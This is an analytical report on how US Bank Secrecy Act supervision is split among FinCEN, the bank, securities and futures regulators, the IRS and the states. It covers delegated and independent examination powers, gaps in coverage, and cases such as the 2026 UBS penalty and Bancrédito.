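# Divided anti-money-laundering supervision in the United States and what it implies for overseeing computing power

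## What the Bank Secrecy Act requires and which agencies check compliance

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) is the main United States law against money laundering, the practice of making the proceeds of crime look like legitimate money. Congress passed it in 1970 and has amended it several times since. Despite its name, the act limits bank secrecy by requiring banks and many other financial businesses to keep records and report certain transactions to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, administers the act, but other agencies do the day-to-day checking. Federal bank regulators examine banks, securities and futures regulators oversee the examination of brokers and funds, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines most of the rest. State agencies examine many of the same businesses under state law.

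### The duties of a covered business

Laundering typically has three steps, according to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Criminals place illegal cash in the financial system, move it through transfers and accounts to confuse the trail, and then bring it back as apparently clean money. The BSA's requirements are meant to leave a trail that investigators can still follow.

The oldest requirement is that a covered business keep records of its customers' transactions, including wire transfers. A bank that sells a money order or similar instrument for more than $3,000 must also verify the buyer's identity.

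Covered businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 by or for one person in one day. Banks, casinos, securities and futures firms, and money services businesses (MSBs) file a currency transaction report. MSBs are nonbanks that transmit money, cash checks, exchange currency or do similar work. Insurers, dealers in precious metals and a few others report cash payments on a different form with the same threshold. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department might raise the threshold, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported. FinCEN has lowered it for MSBs along parts of the southwest border, which must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027, according to the law firm newsletter Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

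A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a business files with FinCEN about a transaction that may involve crime. The business has to judge whether to file, because no fixed dollar amount makes a transaction suspicious. It may not reveal that a SAR exists, but FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may discuss the underlying facts with its customer.

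Examiners focus mostly on the fourth duty, the anti-money-laundering (AML) program. It has four required parts, which FinCEN (2026) calls the "four pillars": internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training, and independent testing. Recent rules use the term AML/CFT, which adds countering the financing of terrorism. *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), a chapter of the IRS's staff manual, explains that an MSB's own employee may do the independent testing, provided that employee is not the compliance officer and does not report to them. FinCEN and three of the four federal banking agencies proposed new program rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July.

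Finally, a business must know who its customers are. Banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures firms must run formal customer identification programs and carry out continuing due diligence on their customers. Casinos and some sellers of prepaid cards have looser identification duties, and many other covered businesses have no formal program of this kind. FinCEN proposed changes to the due diligence rules on November 17, 2026 (FDIC, 2026).

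### How coverage grew, and why each sector kept its supervisor

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) in 1970 because of growing reports that people were carrying bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks. It made the Treasury responsible for compliance, and a clause now codified at *12 U.S.C. § 1958* let the Treasury pass that responsibility to the agencies that already supervised the businesses concerned. Bank examiners already visited banks to check that they were financially sound, so they could look at the cash reports during the same visit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) still worked that way in June 1987, when it described to Congress one examination program for both soundness and the BSA (FDIC 1987). Its examiners covered about 8,300 state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System.

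Ten years after the act, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress, could not establish how well businesses were complying. The bank regulators' examinations suggested that fewer than 2 percent of institutions failed to meet the reporting requirements, but studies by the Treasury and the Customs Service suggested that a significant number of transactions might be going unreported. By October 1985 the Treasury had delegated enforcement to seven federal regulators, and GAO (1985) found that they generally put their own missions ahead of the BSA. The regulators had no detailed procedures for BSA examinations and tended to assign less experienced staff to them.

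The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made money laundering a federal crime and banned splitting cash transactions to stay under the reporting threshold. It also required each federal banking regulator to make the institutions it supervises set up procedures for complying with the BSA. This gave the bank regulators a BSA duty directly from Congress, in addition to the one Treasury had delegated to them, which matters for who can overrule whom.

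The Treasury created FinCEN in 1990 because financial investigators lacked intelligence analysis and resources, according to FinCEN's own timeline. In 1992 Congress authorized the Treasury to require AML programs and reports of suspicious transactions. The Treasury Secretary delegated overall authority for the BSA to FinCEN's director only in 1994. By then bank examiners had been checking compliance for well over a decade, so FinCEN took charge of an arrangement it had not designed. In August 2004 it added an office to oversee and work with the examining agencies, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009).

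Congress also extended coverage beyond banks. It required car dealers and people who handle real estate closings to file cash reports, and later required MSBs to register with the Treasury, though that requirement did not take effect until the end of 2001. The largest step was the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. It extended the AML program requirement from banks to financial institutions generally, including securities and futures firms, MSBs and insurers. It also tightened customer identification requirements and made FinCEN a bureau of the Treasury.

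As with banks, the existing regulators of the new sectors took on the job of checking compliance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already regulated securities brokers and mutual funds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated futures firms. Both commissions work largely through self-regulatory organizations (SROs), industry bodies that examine their own members under a federal regulator's oversight. FinCEN reasoned in 2002 that it should apply the program requirement to brokers and futures merchants through the SROs, because the SROs and the two commissions had greatly sped up the adoption of programs in their industries.

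The IRS examines money transmitters, casinos and jewelers, which had no federal financial regulator. Its delegated authority covers the financial institutions that the bank, securities and futures regulators do not examine. The IRS is a tax agency, and GAO noted that people generally do not consider it a regulator. The list of businesses it covers has kept growing. Nonbank mortgage lenders were added in 2012, and in 2013 FinCEN issued guidance that businesses exchanging virtual currency generally count as money transmitters.

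### Who examines whom

The table compares GAO's count from early 2009 with FinCEN's estimates from April 2026, most of which use data from 2024 and 2025. A dash means GAO gave no figure.

| Type of business | Federal agency responsible for examination | GAO, 2009 | FinCEN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and credit unions with a federal regulator | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Federal Reserve, FDIC, National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | 16,664 | 8,623 |
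| Banks without a federal regulator | IRS | – | 365 |
| Securities broker-dealers | SEC, with SROs | about 5,550 | 3,278 |
| Mutual funds | SEC | 683 | 1,355 |
| Futures commission merchants and introducing brokers | CFTC, through SROs | 1,799 | 954 |
| MSBs | IRS | more than 200,000 identified | 24,856 principals and 307,212 agents |
| Casinos and card clubs | IRS | – | 1,299 |
| Insurance companies | IRS | – | 717 |
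| Dealers in precious metals, stones or jewels | IRS | IRS had not identified them all | 6,742 |
| Loan or finance companies | IRS | – | 13,342 |
| Operators of credit card systems | IRS | – | 4 |
| Government-sponsored housing finance enterprises | Federal Housing Finance Agency | – | 13 |
| Total | | | 368,760 |

The number of banks and credit unions has nearly halved since 2009, and futures firms have declined about as steeply. The IRS is now assigned about 96 percent of all covered businesses. Most of these are MSB agents, which are often shops that offer money transfers on behalf of a larger company, the principal. Excluding agents, the IRS still has roughly three quarters of covered businesses. These figures count each firm once, whether it is a large bank or a jewelry wholesaler, and don't measure how much money passes through it.

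Some of the figures are not closely comparable. GAO's 683 mutual funds represented 8,752 registered funds, while FinCEN counted investment companies that file a particular form with the SEC. The apparent doubling may therefore only reflect a change of unit. GAO's MSB figure covers businesses the IRS had identified, and FinCEN's figure for agents is an estimate from internal data. FinCEN used Census Bureau industry codes from 2022 for precious-metals dealers and loan companies, and these codes match the legal categories only approximately.

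The agency in the second column also does not always examine the business itself. In 2009 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve either alternated with state examiners at state-chartered banks or conducted joint examinations with them, and state supervisors conducted the BSA examinations at all state-chartered credit unions. SROs examined most broker-dealers and did all of the examining in futures, where the CFTC supervised their work. The column omits the states because FinCEN delegates examination only to federal agencies. State agencies act under their own laws, and FinCEN may rely on their findings.

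FinCEN estimates that 8,000 to 10,000 federal examiners check compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. The federal banking agencies review each bank's AML program every 12 to 18 months, a schedule set by their general supervision of banks. That schedule does not indicate how often the IRS examines the businesses it is responsible for, which are far more numerous.

When FinCEN delegated examination to other agencies, it kept the power to impose civil penalties under the BSA. The bank, securities and futures regulators can also take their own enforcement actions, such as fines or binding orders. The IRS has almost no such power. When it finds a serious violation, it can write to the business and suggest corrections, but it must refer the case to FinCEN for a penalty. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department.

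### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

GAO distinguishes between fragmentation and duplication, though critics of this arrangement often use the terms interchangeably. Since 2010, the law has required GAO to report to Congress every year on federal programs with duplicative goals or activities. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for auditors and policymakers, defines the terms.

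GAO defines fragmentation as more than one federal agency, or more than one part of an agency, working in the same broad area of national need when there is room to improve the service. In 2009, for example, GAO found that all the federal regulators were examining for compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act but had no regular forum in which to compare their methods without industry present. A division of labor that works well is not fragmentation in this sense, and GAO accepts in its guide that several agencies may sometimes be appropriate because of the size or complexity of the task.

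Overlap means that several agencies or programs have similar goals, carry out similar activities to reach them, or serve similar groups. For example, when a financial group owns both a bank and a securities broker, a bank regulator checks the bank's AML controls while the SEC or an SRO checks the broker's.

Duplication is narrower than fragmentation or overlap, and occurs when two or more agencies do the same thing for, or to, the same recipients. The IRS and a state would duplicate work if both examined one money transmitter's AML program in the same year without telling each other. GAO saw a risk of this in 2009 because the IRS had not fully coordinated its schedule with the states, but it described the duplication as potential and did not count cases. GAO treats the three conditions as a continuum because it sees fragmentation and overlap as possible early signs of duplication.

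A gap, which lies outside that continuum, exists where nobody examines a business, either because no rule covers it or because the responsible agency never gets there. Nonbank mortgage lenders were in the first kind of gap until 2012, when they first had to run AML programs. The second kind is harder to see because the business has an examiner on paper. It can also occur alongside duplication, as when two agencies both examine a large money transmitter while neither examines a small one nearby. Better scheduling would spare the large firm a visit, but it would help with the small one only if an agency used the time saved to examine it.

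## Delegated, independent and relied-upon powers to examine

Whether a covered business has a federal examiner depends largely on one Treasury regulation, 31 CFR 1010.810, which delegates FinCEN's power to examine to other federal agencies. Most of those agencies also have independent authority under statutes that FinCEN does not administer. Which authority an agency is using matters when agencies disagree, when one of them wants to punish the business, and when FinCEN changes a requirement. A bank may not notice the difference during a visit, because the same examiner checks the same files under either authority.

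### What FinCEN keeps and what it passes on

The BSA gives its powers to the Treasury Secretary. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(a), which OpenJurist reproduces, the Secretary may examine a financial institution's books and delegate powers to "an appropriate supervising agency". The regulation *§ 1010.810* sets out who received which powers, and CustomsMobile reproduces its text as it stood in February 2026.

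Paragraph (a) gives FinCEN's director overall authority for enforcement and compliance, including coordinating and directing other agencies "exercising delegated authority". That wording doesn't cover an agency acting under its own statute, even if it is examining the same AML program.

Paragraph (b) delegates only the power to examine. The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and NCUA each examine for BSA compliance the institutions they regularly examine for safety and soundness. A bank that switches from a national to a state charter therefore gets a new BSA examiner without any decision by FinCEN. Paragraph (b) still lists the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989.

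The SEC, the CFTC and the Federal Housing Finance Agency likewise receive the power to examine the sectors they already regulate. Customs and Border Protection checks compliance with the rules on carrying cash across the border.

The IRS examines the businesses that the list does not assign to another agency, so a business that newly comes under the BSA goes to the IRS unless the Treasury amends the list. The Treasury amended it for investment advisers in September 2024 but has delayed the change until January 1, 2028.

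Paragraph (c) assigns criminal investigations to the IRS, except those involving cross-border cash, which Customs investigates. Under paragraph (d), authority to impose civil penalties for BSA violations "lies with the Director of FinCEN".

Paragraph (e) requires every agency with delegated authority to send FinCEN periodic reports, in the form and at the intervals the director chooses. An agency "may" also submit evidence of a specific violation at any time, so the regulation alone does not oblige an examiner who finds a violation to refer it to FinCEN. Paragraph (f) allows both the director and the delegated agencies to examine a domestic institution's records, so FinCEN kept its own power to examine when it delegated that power to others.

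Paragraph (g) makes an exception for the reports that Americans file on their foreign bank accounts. Under a memorandum of agreement, FinCEN has given the IRS nearly all its powers over these reports, including the power to assess and collect civil penalties, issue rulings and seek injunctions. This suggests that the Treasury has chosen not to give the IRS penalty power over casinos and money transmitters. It could apparently grant that power without a new statute.

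The IRS does have one enforcement tool across most of the BSA, the summons. BankersOnline's *Sec. 1010.912 Persons who may issue summons* lists the officials who may demand records or testimony for civil enforcement of the act, all of them from FinCEN, the IRS or Customs. The bank regulators are not on the list, but this matters little because banking law gives them their own subpoena powers.

### The bank regulators' own duty

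Section 8(s) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818(s)) contains the BSA duty that Congress gave the bank regulators in 1986. In every examination of a federally insured bank, the regulators must review the bank's procedures for complying with the BSA and describe any problem with them in the examination report.

The statute also requires the agency to issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank has failed to establish and maintain the procedures, or has failed to correct a problem that the agency previously reported to it. Such an order is binding and requires the bank to stop a violation and correct it. Section 206(q) of the Federal Credit Union Act is a parallel provision for credit unions, as Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Explain Policy on BSA/AML Cease and Desist Orders* noted.

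The four agencies published a joint statement on how they apply these provisions. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2020), they will issue an order in the two situations the statute describes. For other weaknesses, such as deficient suspicious activity reports (SARs), they may choose between formal and informal action. The agencies also exercise judgment in the mandatory part, since they decide whether a flawed program amounts to a failure to maintain one. The FDIC sought a cease-and-desist order against California Pacific Bank, alleging that the bank had failed to maintain an adequate program and to file a required SAR.

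Section 1818(s) is only part of the bank regulators' independent authority. The Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations* reproduces an older provision under which the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, appoints examiners to examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller considers necessary. Another subsection, 12 U.S.C. 1818(i), allows the banking agencies to fine banks for violating laws and regulations generally. In its *Consent Order* (2023) against American Express National Bank, the OCC used section 1818(i) to penalize a breach of 31 CFR 1020.220, the customer identification rule for banks, which is part of the Treasury's BSA regulations. FinCEN's control over penalties under paragraph (d) therefore does not stop another agency from fining a bank for breaking a BSA rule.

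The OCC is unusual because, like FinCEN, it is a bureau of the Treasury. Even so, the OCC's founding statute largely prevents the Treasury Secretary from settling a dispute between them. In the 2011 edition of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller works under the Secretary's general direction, but the Secretary may not intervene in the OCC's enforcement actions unless another law specifically allows it.

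### Relying on state examinations

Congress added what is now 31 U.S.C. 5318(a)(6) in 2014. The clause allows the Treasury Secretary to rely on a state agency's examinations of a category of financial institution if the state's law either requires those institutions to comply with the BSA or authorizes the agency to make sure that they do.

FinCEN transfers no power when it relies on a state examination. A state examiner who reviews a money transmitter's AML program acts under state law whether or not FinCEN relies on the result. FinCEN cannot direct that examiner under paragraph (a) of the regulation, which covers only delegated authority. Its remedy for poor state work is to stop relying on it and have a federal agency examine the business.

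### What would happen if FinCEN withdrew a delegation

The Treasury made the delegations by regulation and could withdraw them the same way. If it deleted the OCC from paragraph (b), the OCC would still have to review every national bank's AML program and issue orders against those that fell short under section 1818(s), and it could still fine banks for breaching BSA rules under section 1818(i). FinCEN would lose its claim to direct the OCC's BSA examinations and its right to periodic reports under paragraph (e), so it would lose more than the OCC would.

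The securities and futures regulators appear to be in a similar position. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which concerns the brokerage firm UBS Financial Services, describes the SEC and CFTC as each having both delegated authority and separate authority under their own titles of the U.S. Code. They use the separate authority to enforce rules similar to FinCEN's.

Withdrawing the IRS's delegation would have a much larger effect. The IRS would keep its tax powers, and the tax code would still require businesses to report large cash payments. But the IRS could no longer examine a money transmitter's or casino's AML program, because no statute independently authorizes it to do so. About 354,000 businesses, by FinCEN's 2026 estimates, would lose their federal examiner. State agencies could still examine the businesses they license, and FinCEN could examine the rest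 itself under paragraph (f), but FinCEN is small and could examine few of them.

FinCEN therefore has the most legal control over the agency it would find hardest to replace. It has the least over the bank regulators, who examine most often and can also punish the violations they find. FinCEN's 2026 proposal that these regulators consult it before acting is an attempt to influence how they use powers that it did not grant and cannot revoke.

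### Examining and punishing

For a bank, the agency that finds a violation can usually punish it as well. In October 2026 the OCC issued a cease-and-desist order against American Express National Bank and fined it $350 million. Newsroom America's *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) reports the OCC's finding that, over the past decade, the bank had failed to promptly and fully identify and report about $13 billion in suspected trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise illegal money as payment for goods. The OCC also found that the bank's risk assessment had concentrated on deposit accounts, although credit and charge cards were the larger business.

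The Federal Reserve issued an order against two of the bank's parent companies at the same time. In its announcement, the OCC presented the case as a joint effort with the Federal Reserve and did not mention FinCEN. It did not need a referral or FinCEN's permission to impose a penalty of this size.

FinCEN and the bank regulators also have to prove different things. To impose its larger penalties, FinCEN must show that a violation was willful, though in civil cases reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough. It can impose up to $71,545 a day for a willful AML program violation, but only up to $1,430 for a single negligent violation. For the lowest tier of fines under section 1818(i), a bank regulator must show only that the bank broke a law or regulation. It can therefore impose a modest fine for a careless breach more easily than FinCEN can impose a substantial one.

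When several agencies take action against the same conduct, each brings its own case under its own law. FinCEN treats other agencies' fines as one factor in setting its penalty, and it may credit those payments against the amount due.

### One group, four businesses

As an example of the full arrangement, suppose a financial group owns a national bank, a state-chartered bank outside the Federal Reserve System, a securities broker-dealer and a money transmitter licensed in several states. Assume also that both banks have federal deposit insurance and that the bank regulators do not examine the transmitter for soundness.

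| Business | Examiner | Power the examiner uses | Who can fine the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | Delegated and independent | OCC, FinCEN |
| State-chartered bank | FDIC | Delegated and independent | FDIC, FinCEN |
| | State banking agency | State law | The state |
| Broker-dealer | SEC | Delegated and independent | SEC, FinCEN |
| | FINRA, the brokers' SRO | Its authority over members | FINRA |
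| Money transmitter | IRS | Delegated only | FinCEN |
| | Agencies of the licensing states | State law | Each of those states |

The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding company and can issue orders against that company, as it did with American Express. State agencies do not examine the national bank. The OCC explained in a 2004 rulemaking that only it or its authorized representatives may inspect national banks, subject to exceptions in federal law.

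Suppose the group runs one transaction monitoring system for all four businesses, and for two years the system fails to record who sent incoming foreign wires. An OCC examiner notices this at the national bank. If the OCC concludes that the bank has failed to maintain an adequate program, it must issue a cease-and-desist order and may also impose a fine. The order binds the national bank but not its sister companies.

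The FDIC examines the state-chartered bank on its own schedule and could judge the same fault more or less serious. FINRA or the SEC could discover the fault at the broker-dealer and bring separate cases. An IRS examiner could write to the money transmitter about it, but only FinCEN could impose a federal civil penalty on the company under the BSA. FinCEN is the only agency in the table that could fine all four businesses, so only it could treat the fault as a single failure. To do so, it would have to learn of the fault from the other agencies or from the group.

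The states could fine the transmitter without waiting for FinCEN. Orrick's *OCC denies national trust bank charter application over alleged BSA/AML deficiencies* (2026) describes a consent order that several states jointly reached with the U.S. subsidiary of a British payments company. The order alleged numerous deficiencies in the subsidiary's AML program and carried a $4.2 million penalty. It became public less than a month after the group's U.S. holding company applied to charter a national trust bank. The OCC cited the order when it refused the application in July 2026, so the states' findings affected a federal decision even though no state had delegated power.

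The division of examinations between the IRS and the bank regulators could also change. If the Federal Reserve began to examine the transmitter regularly for safety and soundness, paragraph (b) would move the transmitter's BSA examination from the IRS to the Federal Reserve. The company's business would be the same, but its new examiner could also take enforcement action against it.

### The 2026 UBS penalty

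UBS Financial Services, a U.S. brokerage owned by the Swiss bank UBS, is both a securities broker-dealer and a futures merchant, so it answers to the SEC, the CFTC and FINRA as well as FinCEN. All four acted against it. On August 3, 2026, FinCEN announced a $125 million penalty, the largest against a broker-dealer for Bank Secrecy Act violations.

The underlying fault was that, from 2004, the firm's automated monitoring system did not capture who sent or received foreign currency wires in commodities accounts, or which countries the money moved between. The firm settled with FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA over these failures in 2018, when FinCEN fined it $14.5 million. The firm told FinCEN it expected to have a new system by mid-2019.

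Before the new system arrived in March 2021, the firm checked wires in commodities accounts with a manual report. Staff queried four systems, pasted the results into a spreadsheet and reviewed them quarterly at best. The new system also had gaps until the second quarter of 2023. From January 2019 to June 2023, the firm did not properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign currency wires worth over $10.5 billion. A single program violation lasting that whole period would allow FinCEN to impose a penalty of about $117 million at its daily maximum rate, before counting any unfiled SARs.

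The SEC and FINRA settled their cases for $20 million each, and the CFTC settled for $8 million. FinCEN credited all $48 million against its own $125 million penalty. Of the remaining $77 million, $62 million goes to the Treasury, and $15 million is due by the end of May 2028 unless FinCEN waives it in return for spending on an independent review of the AML program. The four penalties total $173 million on paper (Chepkova, 2026, *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*), but the firm will pay at most $125 million. If FinCEN would have set the same penalty alone, the other three cases did not increase the amount the firm owes, though it still had to deal with four parallel investigations.

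The agencies therefore coordinated well on the penalty, but the record on detection is more mixed. UBS did not tell FinCEN that the problem had continued, and FinCEN learned of it only through an investigation it opened after a regulatory examination. FINRA's examiners also contributed by asking questions in late 2020 that led the firm to revisit a coding error, which had caused it to undercount wires for about two years.

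On the other hand, a firm left a known fault uncorrected for more than four years, though it had three other regulators and was already under a FinCEN order. In an internal slide deck from January 2019, the firm acknowledged that the manual report was, "as noted by the regulators", still not effective. FinCEN's order does not name those regulators, so the remark does not show that one agency knew something the others did not. FinCEN had accepted the firm's assurances in 2018 and could have asked about the new system once the mid-2019 date passed.

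### The November 2026 filing disruption

In November 2026 FinCEN disclosed that an intruder had accessed some of its systems, and it took part of its network offline. The website for filing BSA reports kept working, though some services were at risk of interruption (Otto 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). On November 24 FinCEN granted relief to institutions that had been using one channel, Secure Data Transfer Mode, as of November 18. Affected filers had until December 30 (Constantin 2026, *FinCEN hack*).

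FinCEN could excuse these institutions only from its own requirements. The bank regulators have their own rules requiring banks to file SARs, such as the OCC's rule for national banks, 12 CFR 21.11. A national bank that missed a deadline with FinCEN's permission could still have breached the OCC's rule.

The four federal banking agencies closed that gap on November 25 with a joint statement, which Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026) describes. They promised not to cite violations or take enforcement action over reports delayed by the disruption, under either the BSA requirements or their own parallel ones, to the same extent as FinCEN's relief. They also adopted in advance any later change FinCEN might make to its relief for this disruption, so they would not need to issue a new statement each time.

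The same four agencies had done something similar a few months earlier. When FinCEN set out an enforcement policy on July 31 to support economic recovery and earthquake relief in Venezuela, their staffs issued a statement to reinforce it, according to NCUA's *Joint Statement of Enforcement Policy* (2026).

In November the duplication left banks uncertain for a day at most. The delay was short because all four agencies agreed with FinCEN, which could not have ordered them to waive their own rules. If the FDIC had declined to join, the national bank in the hypothetical group would have had relief from both FinCEN and its regulator, but the state-chartered bank would have had it only from FinCEN. The joint statement did not cover the broker-dealer or the money transmitter, because the four agencies supervise neither.

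## Financial businesses that had no rule or no examiner

The USA PATRIOT Act required every "financial institution" to run an AML program, and Congress had defined that term broadly enough to include pawnbrokers, travel agencies and car dealers. Many of these businesses have never had to comply, because FinCEN exempted whole industries by regulation. Several hundred banks also had no program rule for almost two decades, because the rule for banks covered only those with a federal regulator. Dealers in precious metals and jewels had both a rule and an examiner, the IRS, but the IRS did not know who they all were.

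### The exemptions of 2002

Congress allowed the Treasury to exempt businesses from the program requirement (FinCEN 2008). On April 29, 2002, FinCEN issued program rules for banks, securities and futures firms, casinos, MSBs, mutual funds and credit card systems, and used that power to defer the requirement for everyone else until October 24. According to the law firm Steptoe, the deferred financial businesses were insurers, private bankers, loan and finance companies, pawnbrokers, commodity pool operators, commodity trading advisors and some investment companies. The others on its list were travel agencies, telegraph companies, jewelry and precious-metals dealers, people who handle real estate closings, and businesses that sell cars, boats or aircraft.

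FinCEN wanted time to study the laundering risks in these industries and design suitable requirements. The PATRIOT Act also obliged it to consider whether the requirements fitted the businesses' size, location and activities, so it could not apply the rules for banks unchanged to pawnshops.

It then ended the exemption one industry at a time. Dealers in precious metals and jewels got a rule in June 2005, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Programs for Dealers in Precious Metals, Stones, or Jewels*. Insurers and some loan and finance companies followed. In April 2026 FinCEN listed eleven industries with program rules, and the list did not include pawnbrokers, travel agencies, telegraph companies, vehicle sellers, real estate closings, commodity pool operators or commodity trading advisors. The regulation that exempts such businesses, eCFR's *Exempted anti-money laundering programs for certain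 financial institutions*, still contains the word "temporary". The deferral was meant to last six months but has lasted more than 24 years for these industries.

Some exempt businesses have other duties. Car dealers and people who handle real estate closings must report large cash payments, and FinCEN wrote a separate rule on transfers of residential property, due to take effect on December 1, 2025. Two months before that date, FinCEN postponed the rule in its *Exemptive Relief Order to Delay the Effective Date* (2025). It is hard to say how much laundering the exemptions have allowed, partly because most exempt businesses do not have to file suspicious activity reports either, and so produce little evidence.

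### Investment advisers

The BSA's definition of a financial institution does not name investment advisers. FinCEN covered them under a catch-all clause, which lets it add a business whose activities are similar to, related to or a substitute for those of a listed institution. FinCEN first proposed program rules for advisers in the early 2000s, along with rules for commodity trading advisors and certain hedge funds and other unregistered funds. It withdrew all these proposals in November 2008, as GAO noted.

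In September 2024, FinCEN adopted a rule requiring advisers to run AML programs, report suspicious activity and keep records, starting on January 1, 2026. The Treasury later announced that it would delay the rule and reconsider its scope (FinCEN, *Treasury Announces Postponement and Reopening of Investment Adviser Rule*, 2025). The rule is now due to start on January 1, 2028, about 25 years after the first proposal.

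The SEC already inspects registered advisers and examines the AML programs of the mutual funds they manage. GAO reported in 2009 that these fund examinations were complicated because a mutual fund has no employees and depends on its adviser. An SEC examiner could check a mutual fund's AML program but have no program rule to apply to the same adviser's work for other clients.

FinCEN's *Delaying the Effective Date of the Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism* (2026) summarizes arguments for and against the delay from 22 comments. Supporters said that an AML program takes several years to plan, budget for and build, and that rushed programs would be costly and inefficient. They also wanted FinCEN to settle some questions first, such as when affiliated firms may share SARs. Some commenters argued that monitoring designed for banks would be a poor fit for registered advisers,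 who generally have limited control over their clients' transactions. Solowiejczyk and Dailey's *FinCEN Delays Investment Adviser AML/CFT Rule to January 2028* describes the programs the rule requires as "bank-like".

FinCEN agreed that the rule might need tailoring to different kinds of adviser. At the end of 2024 there were 15,870 registered advisers and 5,743 that report to regulators without fully registering, and the rule would cover most of them. FinCEN also cited the administration's deregulatory policy. It estimated that the delay would save about $1.45 billion, mostly by removing the compliance costs it had expected in 2026 and 2027. It acknowledged this figure could be too high, because some firms had already spent money preparing.

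Opponents of the delay, including financial transparency groups, replied that it would give sanctioned people, corrupt officials and terrorist organizations longer to exploit the gap. They said advisers had already had nearly two years to prepare, though the rule was published only about 16 months before its original start date. They also pointed out that many advisers, especially those affiliated with banks or broker-dealers, already had parts of an anti-money-laundering program.

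The argument about fit seems stronger than the one about preparation time. FinCEN could have given firms more time without reconsidering whom the rule should cover, but waiting until 2028 would not by itself fix a badly fitting rule.

The evidence mostly shows a risk of harm rather than actual harm. A 2024 Treasury assessment described how money launderers and terrorist financiers might misuse investment advisers. When FinCEN delayed the rule, it acknowledged that those risks remained. It estimated in dollars what the delay would save, but not what it would cost to leave the risks in place for longer.

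### Banks without a federal regulator

The federal banking agencies have required AML programs at federally insured banks and credit unions since 1987. When FinCEN applied the PATRIOT Act's program requirement to banks in April 2002, a bank met it by complying with its federal regulator's existing program rule. Banks without a federal regulator had no such rule to follow, and in November 2002 FinCEN exempted them from the requirement indefinitely.

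The rule was missing because the regulator was missing, so divided supervision produced this gap fairly directly. But the gap was avoidable, because FinCEN had the power to write program standards for these banks itself, and it eventually did so in *Customer Identification Programs, Anti-Money Laundering Programs, and Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Banks* (2020).

By FinCEN's estimate, the 2020 rule affected 567 institutions:

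| Type of institution | Number |
|---|---|
| State-chartered trust companies that take no deposits | 297 |
| Credit unions without federal insurance | 228 |
| International banking entities | 29 |
| State-chartered banks and savings associations without federal insurance | 12 |
| Private banks | 1 |

Before 2020, the BSA already required these institutions to file cash reports and SARs and keep certain records. From 2003, the private banks, credit unions and trust companies also had to run customer identification programs. That year, FinCEN also proposed extending this requirement to the remaining banks without a federal regulator, but it never finalized the proposal.

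In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, reviewed the United States and recommended requiring AML programs at three categories of state-chartered bank without federal supervision. FinCEN proposed a rule that August and received eight comments, all in favor, but took four years to finalize it. Banks had until March 15, 2021 to comply, and by then the gap had lasted almost 19 years.

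Cost does not explain the wait very well. FinCEN expected the rule to cost banks relatively little, because a bank that files SARs already needs a way to detect suspicious activity, and state regulators generally required compliance policies too. One commenter asked for two years to prepare, and FinCEN allowed 180 days.

The evidence of harm is better here than for advisers. After the 2016 proposal, law enforcement agencies told FinCEN of specific cases in which criminals had exploited the missing coverage. FinCEN mentioned multiple investigations involving terrorist financing, espionage, drug trafficking and public corruption. It did not name the banks or give amounts, so the scale is unknown.

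### Bancrédito

Bancrédito International Bank and Trust Corporation was one of the banks that the 2020 rule newly covered. It opened in San Juan in 2008 as an international banking entity, a type of bank that Puerto Rico licenses to serve people living outside the territory. Many of its customers were in Venezuela. In September 2023 FinCEN fined it $15 million, the first enforcement action under the 2020 rule, according to American Banker's *Puerto Rico bank linked to bribery scandal*.

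Bancrédito filed no suspicious activity reports (SARs) before 2016. FinCEN later identified hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious transactions that the bank had failed to report on time. In one case, a customer opened an account for a real estate company in June 2016 and told the bank to expect $50,000 to $100,000 a month. Starting in July, lawyers for a close relative of the customer sent the account more than $13.6 million. The relative, a former executive of a Venezuelan state bank, had been convicted by a U.S. court in a bribery and money laundering case. Bancrédito did not independently verify the explanation it received or file a timely SAR.

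The record only partly supports blaming this on the missing federal program rule. Bancrédito always had a federal duty to file SARs, and Puerto Rico's law required it to comply with the BSA and adopt written policies for doing so. The territory's financial regulator, the Office of the Commissioner of Financial Institutions (OCIF), examined the bank in 2010, 2012 and 2014 and found BSA deficiencies each time. In October 2015 the bank signed a consent order promising to fix them.

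OCIF found more violations in 2017 and 2019. After the 2019 examination it told the bank to file late SARs on more than 300 transactions. The bank agreed to only 182, and in many of those reports it disputed that the activity was suspicious. An independent review in 2022 supported OCIF's original findings.

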